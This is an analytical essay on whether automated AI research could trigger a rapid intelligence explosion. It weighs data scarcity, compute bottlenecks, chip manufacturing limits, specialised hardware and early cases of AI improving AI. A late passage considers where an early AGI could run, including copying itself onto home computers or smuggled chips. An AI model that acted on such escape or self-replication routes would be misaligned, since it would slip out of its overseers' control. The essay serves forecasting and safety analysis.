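These figures probably understate progress at the frontier. The largest training runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentions. Patel and Han think careful selection of text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad examples. They also argue that research on model design helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show. They studied only pretraining, although many recent gains came from later stages.

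There is also evidence that a shortage of data may not matter much. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms could partly make up for a lack of new text.

Even if data explains most past progress, AI might be able to continue that progress by itself. Greenblatt points out that researchers can often find better data by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that works best. Automated researchers could do the same. Filtering the same text can produce only limited gains, but AIs could also write new training problems with answers that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build such problems, so large improvements may remain.

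The gains from data therefore count toward *r* only to the extent that AIs can produce useful data themselves. They probably can in mathematics and programming. In fields where good examples have to come from human experts or slow real-world experiments, *r* could be well below one even if AI research on algorithms is highly productive.

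## Can more AI researchers make up for scarce computing power?

Estimates of *r* treat research effort as one quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and testing. With a fixed number of chips, better software can multiply the amount of thinking but add little capacity for testing. Suppose testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for one day, and a company has 100,000 chips for experiments. It can test 100 ideas a day, whether it has 100 researchers or a million. If each of the million had one idea, testing them all would take about 27 years.

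AI researchers could test only their best ideas and design experiments that need fewer chips. Sceptics accept this but think it helps only up to a point. In their view, once the AIs learn as much as they can from each experiment, further progress takes more experiments, and the number needed keeps rising because the easiest ideas are found first. Without new chips, progress then slows.

### The substitution formula and its ceiling

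Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research it is:

research output = [*a* × compute^ρ + (1 − *a*) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Output here is the speed of software progress, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Compute means experimental compute only, and labour includes both human and AI researchers. The weight *a* reflects how important compute is, and the exponent ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other:

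elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If compute and labour both start at 1, output also starts at 1. If labour then grows without limit while compute stays fixed, and ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks to zero and output approaches *a*^(1/ρ). With equal weights (*a* = 0.5), this ceiling is 2 times the starting output if ρ is −1, and 0.5^(−5), or 32 times, if ρ is −0.2. The table shows how quickly output approaches the ceiling.

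| ρ | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Ho and Whitfill estimate from company budgets that compute has a weight of about two-thirds. That weight would lower the ceiling from 32-fold to less than eightfold if ρ is −0.2, and from twofold to 1.5-fold if ρ is −1.

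If research output has a ceiling, progress can't accelerate forever unless improvements get easier to find as software gets better. If they did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers would also make faster and faster progress, which has not happened in other industries. Progress could still speed up a great deal before research output reaches the ceiling.

A shortage of compute can prevent runaway progress even when it puts no ceiling on output. If ρ is zero, extra labour always helps, but a 1% increase in labour raises output by only a third of a percent when compute has two-thirds of the weight. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above three, rather than one. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of *r* by three, which puts all the central values below one.

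### What other industries suggest

A well-known estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of just under sixfold. Researchers at Epoch AI used this estimate to argue that a software intelligence explosion could end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about twofold to 100-fold.

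Davidson doubts that we can learn much about AI research from these figures. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and over that range the value of ρ hardly affects output. According to the formula, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if ρ is −1, 40% if it is −0.2 and 41% if it is zero. A small error in measuring the effect of a doubling can therefore cause a very large error in the ceiling.

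Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. One explanation is that companies eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks millions of fast AGIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks, while people would take years. But the AGIs may need to run experiments to learn how to do good research with few experiments.

The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. If they are right, a more capable AI could get much more out of the same chips than a larger number of ordinary researchers.

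Davidson's own estimate of ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He gets it mainly by asking how fast progress could be with unlimited labour. The AIs could think of better ideas, stop failing experiments early and optimise every part of the software, so he finds a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible and one of less than 30-fold somewhat implausible. This is a reasonable way to choose a value, but his estimate of ρ follows from his judgement about the maximum speed-up, so it cannot also be used as evidence for that judgement.

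### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, so they could check how strongly the companies shifted towards compute. If compute per employee rises by 2% for each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2.

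They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute and that scarce compute sets no ceiling on progress. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

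The same data can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to pay, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity is 2. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown eightfold, and a test is useful only if it is a fixed fraction of that size. Each test then needs eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much, and each researcher can run only half as many. Measured in tests instead of compute, the elasticity is 0.5.

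Neither estimate is reliable. Accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer so completely if raw compute were the right measure. This favours the estimate based on large experiments, but that estimate uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant over time, but the calculation depends on changes in that number.

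The more optimistic estimate also varies a good deal. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold, if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Where the research compute goes

The figure of one-third came from a report on how OpenAI divided its spending between "research" and "training" in 2024. But much of what the company counted as training was probably experimental. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data.

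*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

A company behind the leaders can copy methods that already work, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. The estimates are rough, and they measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so they probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

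OpenAI therefore spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research compute as on final runs, not a third as much. If Whitfill and Wu's ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, correcting it would hardly change their estimates, which depend only on how the quantities grew. But if companies shifted compute towards experiments over time, the estimates could be badly wrong.

In 2024, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Even if it had stopped serving them and cancelled every final training run, its budget for experiments and other research would have grown by only about half. Running many more experiments than that would have required new chips or tests that used less compute.

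If companies use a large share of their compute for experiments, they probably find them valuable, but this doesn't show how well labour could replace the experiments. Forecasters who expect a fast take-off still expect experiments to use a lot of compute. In the compute forecast for AI 2027, an automated company uses 35% of its compute for research experiments and only 5% to 10% to run the AIs that design them.

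### Do useful tests have to be large?

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment requires. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow together, so neither limits the other.

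The number of tests can keep pace with the number of AI researchers only if the same efficiency improvements help with both. A better way of storing long conversations, for example, lets a company run more AI researchers but does not reduce the computing power needed to train a test model. If most improvements are of that kind, the number of researchers will grow much faster than the number of tests.

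Sceptics can also answer that experiments must grow along with the largest models. Suppose each experiment has to use 1% of the compute of a final training run. A company that uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for the final run can carry out 900 of them. Better algorithms do not change that number, because they make the final model more capable as well as the test models.

Davidson gives two answers to this. First, researchers may learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller and smaller tests. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

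The historical argument is strong evidence against the extreme case in which nothing can replace a large experiment. But it does not show that extra labour alone is enough, because researchers in those years also had rapidly growing compute for smaller tests.

Davidson adds that AI can improve in several ways, and that only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck for progress to be rapid. Developers might build better tools around a model or have AIs produce training data, even if testing new model designs still took a lot of compute. After accounting for compute bottlenecks, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that increase would take five years.

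He expects bottlenecks to matter mostly in the later stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But the results diverge sooner than that. With 1,000 times the labour, research is about 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and only ten times as fast if it is −0.2. Forethought's simulation of a take-off starts with 900 times the labour, so the difference would matter from the start.

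### Improvements that need large training runs

If researchers rely on small tests, they may miss the most valuable ideas. Small training runs by Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a tenfold gain from recent innovations. To study how the gains change with scale, they also trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

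Extending these trends to larger runs gives the Transformer about a 77-fold advantage at compute levels typical of 2017 and more than a 350-fold advantage at those typical of 2023. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms between those years therefore came from using the same idea with more compute.

The other large gain that depends on scale, about 3.7-fold, comes from better balancing model size and training data. Improvements that help equally at every scale add only about 2.6-fold. Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012 in large runs. In very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than ten years of Moore's law would provide.

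These totals are uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and small errors in the trends become large when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. The study also covers only pretraining and stops before reasoning models.

Even so, the result weakens the case for runaway progress on fixed hardware. A developer whose chip supply stopped growing would keep its current efficiency, but the advantage of its existing methods would no longer grow by itself. Past rates of improvement, and values of *r* based on them, would be too high as forecasts. The developer would also find it harder to recognise new methods of this kind, because a method that is excellent in large runs can look ordinary or harmful in small ones.

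The extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe in an appendix makes the problem easy to see:

capability = min(efficiency, training compute) × training compute

Suppose training compute is 100, in arbitrary units, and efficiency is 10, so capability, their product, is 1,000. If AI researchers raise efficiency to 100, capability rises to 10,000. If they raise it further to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling the compute to 200 would then quadruple capability to 40,000.

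Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why this may not stop an AI with fixed compute. Human researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year, which gave them little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. An AI with no prospect of more chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods, as university groups with small budgets already do.

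This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. Researchers made modest gains in small runs while the richest companies were mostly interested in large ones, so those gains may understate what is possible. But the best ideas may require large runs.

### Waiting for training runs

A new model takes time to train, even when there are enough chips for every experiment. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that training a leading model takes about three months, and examines how much this would delay a take-off that would otherwise accelerate.

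The delay shrinks if the developer uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's central case, software efficiency must double about five times for the pace of progress to double. A sixth doubling could be used to halve training time, so acceleration would take only about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, using an extra doubling to halve training time would make acceleration take twice as long.

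Retraining causes a longer delay if companies do not start shortening their training runs before AI takes over research. In a simple simulation, capabilities reach infinity (a stand-in for the real limit, whatever that is) about five months after full automation if the AIs can use every improvement immediately. If they must keep retraining, this takes about 16 months when the first AGI took 100 days to train, and about ten months when it took 30 days. Some improvements, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a model, need no retraining and could speed up the process.

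Epoch AI finds that the time it takes to train leading language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at about nine months, probably around 2027, because a longer run would do worse than one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Faster progress makes waiting more worthwhile, so if efficiency doubled every month on fixed hardware, the same reasoning would favour runs of about six weeks. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt a take-off in days or weeks, but a weak reason to doubt one within a year or two.

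### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from past trends and should run experiments instead. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve its algorithms. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, a shortage of chips would matter much less than sceptics expect.

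The budgets would have to differ a lot, because doubling labour or compute has nearly the same effect on output across different values of ρ. With 100 times as much labour and the same compute, the formula gives a tenfold increase in output if ρ is zero, sixfold if it is −0.2 and only twofold if it is −1. No company could hire 100 times as many people for a test, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. They also propose a cheaper method, which is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

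Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since studied in small models, and how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. That last question is probably the most important for a take-off on fixed hardware. It is also the hardest for outsiders to study, because testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes a training run that only a few companies can afford.

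## Chip manufacturing and specialised hardware as limits

A developer whose experiments are waiting for compute can buy more chips if they are available. A take-off lasting a year or more would leave time for new hardware to arrive, but the amount would depend on a few factories that were already struggling to meet demand in 2026.

### From design to data centre

Most companies that design AI chips don't make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which produces nearly all the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs, called wafers, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML makes. It then joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory, a step called packaging. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC because of American export controls,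 uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 2 to 3 years for a new chip |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Supply expected to trail demand through 2028 |
| Making the processor | TSMC | Starts about 16 weeks before shipment; years for a new factory |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Shortage expected through 2027 |
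| Packaging | TSMC | About 8 weeks before shipment; up to 8 months for new equipment |
| Power | Utilities and makers of electrical equipment | About 2.5 years for a large transformer in 2025 |

The figure for design comes from *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), a paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. The figure for transformers is an average from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

An order for more of an existing chip could be filled in about four months if the factories had spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before shipment and packages it about 8 weeks before. Adding capacity takes much longer because TSMC has to order machines and build a factory to hold them.

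*'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in December 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told customers "we have no extra wafers" and blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools, with the heads of the toolmakers in the audience. Wei had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but the toolmaker ASML had itself warned in October that its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026). ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025.

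### How fast supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, a much slower pace than in 2023. Some evidence suggests growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI finds that this further slowdown is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which were not yet in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July.

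About half of the growth in total computing power comes from better chips. The performance of a single chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If total computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips must also be growing about 1.6-fold. The balance varies by quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that their combined computing power doubled.

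These two sources of growth matter for self-improvement because AI could speed them up in different ways. Designing a better chip is mostly intellectual work, while making more chips takes buildings, machines and materials.

### The shortage moves along the chain

Packaging held back chip production from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. This nearly fivefold increase in two years shows that a bottleneck in this industry can ease quickly.

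Memory then became the main problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes this to fast-growing demand and newer chips that need much more memory. Nvidia's B300, for instance, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the older H200. The four largest American chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

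All three memory makers have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the ASML machines to equip them. Such funding can persuade a supplier to expand sooner, but the new lines still have to wait for ASML to build the machines. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also warns that today's shortage could lead to overcapacity later. That risk gives memory makers a reason to expand cautiously unless their customers share it.

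The 2025 figures also weaken one of Greenblatt and Mallen's routes to a rapid take-off, in which TSMC switches its advanced factories from other products to AI chips. The four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production that year, so there was plenty to convert. But they already used more than 90% of the packaging and memory, which left little for extra processors.

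Shortages of even minor parts can delay a finished chip. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that Broadcom was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers. Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026) reports a shortage of glass cloth, a material in the bases that connect chips to circuit boards. To get many more chips, an AI would have to remove dozens of such obstacles, and it might run into a new one each time it removed another.

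*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes how the shortage has sent orders to other chip manufacturers and to assembly and testing firms. But these firms can't yet replace TSMC for the most advanced chips.

### Power and places to put the chips

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. If the total computing power of the new chips added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity needed to run them still grows about 1.8-fold a year.

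Building the power supply can take longer than making the chips. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, compared with 16 weeks between making a processor and shipping it. Residents and local governments can also stop a data centre. According to the research group Data Center Watch, local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects by March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion.

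These obstacles have not stopped the largest sites from growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months. So far, power supply has affected where companies build and how much they pay more than whether they can build. It could become a stricter limit if AI made chip production grow much faster than power stations and grids.

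### Which delays could intelligence shorten?

Design is the easiest step to speed up. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and four months to make. If AI could design it in a day, the process would take four months instead of 28, which is seven times as fast. A more intelligent AI could save very little additional time without changing how factories work.

AI could also help existing factories by finding the causes of defects, scheduling machines better and increasing the number of working chips on each wafer. It could work around scarce parts, for example by designing models that need less memory. These gains could be large, and they could come quickly because they don't require new buildings.

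New factories still need concrete, precision machines and trained workers. Better planning can shorten the waits between steps in building them, and better engineering can simplify some of those steps, but much of the work must be done physically. Permits depend on governments, which could approve them quickly in an emergency or refuse them because they fear what the AI is doing.

### AI that designs chips

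Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes two ways AI could improve its own hardware. In one, the *chip-technology loop*, AI does the research and design work of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips make AI more capable, which lets it design still better ones. Forethought expects AI to automate this work later than AI research because the tasks are more varied and much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another inside companies that don't build AI. Testing a new manufacturing process also requires physical experiments.

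AI already does some chip design. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its AlphaChip system arranged 25 blocks of Google's Trillium TPU, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by Google's engineers. Outside researchers have disputed whether the paper that introduced the method compared it fairly with existing tools. AlphaEvolve, another Google system, later simplified a circuit for a TPU.

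OpenAI used its own models to help design a chip with Broadcom. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in October 2025 that the models had greatly reduced the area of some components. He said human engineers could have found the same improvements, but might have needed another month. This automation is useful but far from the loop that Forethought describes, because in these examples AI improved parts of a chip that people had planned, and people still had to get it manufactured.

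Even a much better chip design would take time to raise the world's total computing power. TSMC would need months to adapt its factories and many more to print a large stock of the new chips. Suppose that computing power sold per quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and that from tomorrow every new chip is twice as powerful as planned. The world's total computing power would be only about 20% higher than otherwise after three months, and 60% higher after a year.

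This delay is a serious obstacle to a hardware-driven take-off within weeks, but a much smaller one to a take-off lasting several years.

### Robots that build chip factories

In Forethought's *chip-production loop*, AI and robots do all the work of making chips, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories. More chips would support more AI, which could design better robots and build more factories. Forethought expects this loop to come last because it needs advanced robotics and because factories take years to build.

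The loops that take longest to get going are also the ones that Forethought thinks most likely to accelerate. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, it gives these rough probabilities:

| What AI automates | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| AI software research | 50% |
| Chip research and design, by itself | 65% |
| Software and chip research together | 75% |
| Chip production, by itself | 80% |
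| All three together | 90% |

The estimate for chip research is based on unusually good historical data. Each doubling of research effort has led to about five doublings of computation per dollar, similar to the figure for Moore's law. But that effort included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and gains may become harder to find as chips approach physical limits. The argument for production is simpler. If robots can build robots and everything else a factory needs, then doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build. Any improvement in the robots would make growth faster still, unless raw materials became much harder to get.

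Acceleration can still begin slowly. Suppose the first doubling of chip production takes two years and each later one takes 20% less time. Five doublings would take almost seven years. At the recent pace of one doubling every nine months, the existing industry would complete them in less than four. Forethought considers such a slow start plausible. In one of its scenarios, automated production begins at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours similarly expects that the loops outside software may take five to 20 years instead of a few months.

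### How far hardware could improve

Hardware could still improve a great deal, even if slowly. Chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, according to an estimate used in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take about 16 years, though AI might shorten the time.

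For chips of any kind that erase the bits they work with, they start from Landauer's principle and assume that one 8-bit operation erases about ten bits:

3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

Chips of the time reached about 10¹³, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Cannell objects to using Landauer's limit directly and argues that a reliable bit needs one electronvolt. If he is right, the possible gain falls to about 60,000-fold, which is still much more than the industry has achieved in the past decade.

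They estimate how far chip production could grow from how much energy the chips could use. In early 2025, they estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth might then increase the energy supply 3,000-fold, for a total increase of about five orders of magnitude.

The first of these gains has already shrunk. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so 30 gigawatts of AI data centres running at full load would use almost 1% of it, and reaching 30% would now be a thirtyfold increase. The larger gain, from covering much of the planet with solar panels, would take so much construction that it could hardly help an AI in its first few years of self-improvement.

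### Revenue that buys chips

AI can also get more hardware by earning the money to buy it, without designing or building any. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this *economic loop* can work within a single company or across a whole economy, and that companies are already in it.

In their model, the loop can accelerate even if algorithms never improve. If 1% more training compute and data raised output by more than 1%, and investment rose in proportion to output, each round of investment would pay for a proportionally larger one. More often, the economic loop would add to the others. Software progress slightly too weak to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips might accelerate if it also funded new chips.

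*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this combination. Research in one field can help research in another, and higher output can finance more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these combined effects are stronger than the diminishing returns to new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating software research completely and other sectors by just 5% leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

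The simulation is a good reason not to dismiss explosive growth merely because *r* for software is below one. But it describes a take-off over years, so other people would see the investment happening. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but this does not establish whether AI will take over tasks that fast in mines, factories and power companies.

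Company spending shows how strong the loop already is. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the computing power of new chips is growing 2.5-fold.

A company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. But if a company with an eighth of the world's compute quadrupled its supply every year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, the company would have all of it in less than four and a half years.

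When every company has more money to spend but factories can't expand quickly, much of the money goes into higher prices. TSMC was considering a 20% price increase for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, while suppliers of packaging equipment were taking up to eight months to deliver. Higher prices do encourage suppliers to expand, so the loop still works, but only as fast as they can build.

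Finance could become a limit too. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors, so growth in chip purchases would depend partly on expected sales of AI.

### Chips built for one kind of calculation

Hardware can also improve by becoming more specialised. An ordinary processor has to handle any program, so it uses much of its area and energy to control which operations run next. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and a chip built for that can use far more of its circuits for arithmetic.

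Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs about 200 times as well, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. Some of Google's TPUs provide more computation per dollar than Nvidia's chips, though partly because Nvidia charges a high margin.

One source of these gains, the use of less precise numbers, is nearly exhausted. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 made chips about eight times as fast. Common formats now use only 8 or 4 bits, which leaves little or no room to go further.

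In February 2026 the start-up Taalas presented an extremely specialised chip, with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits. Taalas reported that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times faster than the best existing systems, and uses a tenth of the power. By *AI 2027*'s measure, this is more than a thousand times as fast as a person thinks, but the model is far too weak to do AI research.

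An AGI built into such a chip could be extremely fast and cheap to run. But switching to a better model would require a new chip, which Taalas says it can produce in about two months. If software efficiency were doubling every month, as Eth and Davidson think it might after full automation, each chip would be about two doublings behind when it arrived. Extreme specialisation is therefore most useful when AI progress is slow.

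### The hardware lottery

Specialised chips also influence which ideas succeed. Hooker uses *hardware lottery* to mean that a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Researchers had many of the main ideas behind neural networks by the late 1980s, but for decades ordinary processors ran the networks too slowly for them to compete with other methods. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

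A self-improving AI could face the same problem. Suppose it invents a learning method that needs a hundredth as many operations as today's methods, but in a pattern that makes existing chips run at a hundredth of their usual speed. The new method would take as long as the old one. To benefit from it, the AI would have to wait for a suitable chip, which normally takes years to design and at least several months to produce.

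This would lower the returns to software research on a fixed stock of chips, because some of the best discoveries would be useless at first. The effect might be small. Graphics chips are programmable, so an AI could often rewrite a method to suit them, or it could search mainly among methods that already suit them. But as chips become more specialised, fewer methods will suit them.

The hardware lottery is a particular problem for Byrnes's cortex-like method, but his estimate of the compute needed is so low that a poor match between method and chip might not matter. If the method ran at 1% of a chip's full speed, his upper bound of 10¹⁴ operations per second would require about ten H100s. That rules out a gaming PC, but any company with a data centre could still run very many copies.

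AI can also advance suddenly when a new method suits existing hardware. The graphics chips that made neural networks practical already existed because people had bought them to play video games. When researchers learned to use them, a large hardware overhang became available almost at once. An AI might find another method that suits today's chips unusually well, and millions of those chips would already be available to run it.

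### Where an early AGI could run

If the first AGI needs data-centre chips, it can run in far fewer places than an ordinary program. Peddie notes in *AI chip scarcity reshapes infrastructure strategy* that specialised chips need sites that can power, cool and connect them. An AGI that copied itself onto millions of home computers might run at a useful speed on hardly any of them.

These sites are concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

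Governments can't keep track of every chip, though. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Under the same pessimistic assumptions by which OpenAI could run 14,000 AGI researchers, those chips could run more than 5,000.

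## What AI systems have so far done to improve AI

AI systems have already improved other AI systems, and in a limited sense themselves, on hardware ranging from one chip to several thousand. Most of these cases show a real gain, but very few show a system using each gain to make the next one without extra compute, which a runaway take-off would need.

### AlphaZero and its fixed design

AlphaZero trained for a day by playing against itself on 5,000 specialised chips, and Yudkowsky and Cannell drew opposite conclusions from this. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell also notes that AlphaZero learned no more from each game than a brain would.

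AlphaZero improved through a feedback loop. It played against itself and learned from the results, which made it a stronger opponent in its next games. This training made it much better at Go, but no better at designing Go programs. DeepMind's engineers had designed the learning rule, search procedure and network architecture, and training changed none of these.

Go also suits this kind of loop unusually well. Its rules determine the winner of every game within moments, whereas an AI researcher may wait weeks to learn whether a new training method works. Because Go is simple, the gains from a larger network soon run out.

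### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a Gemini language model to improve programs. The model suggests changes to a program, a computer scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two results. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel (a small routine that chips run over and over) in Gemini's training by 23%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in data centres, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

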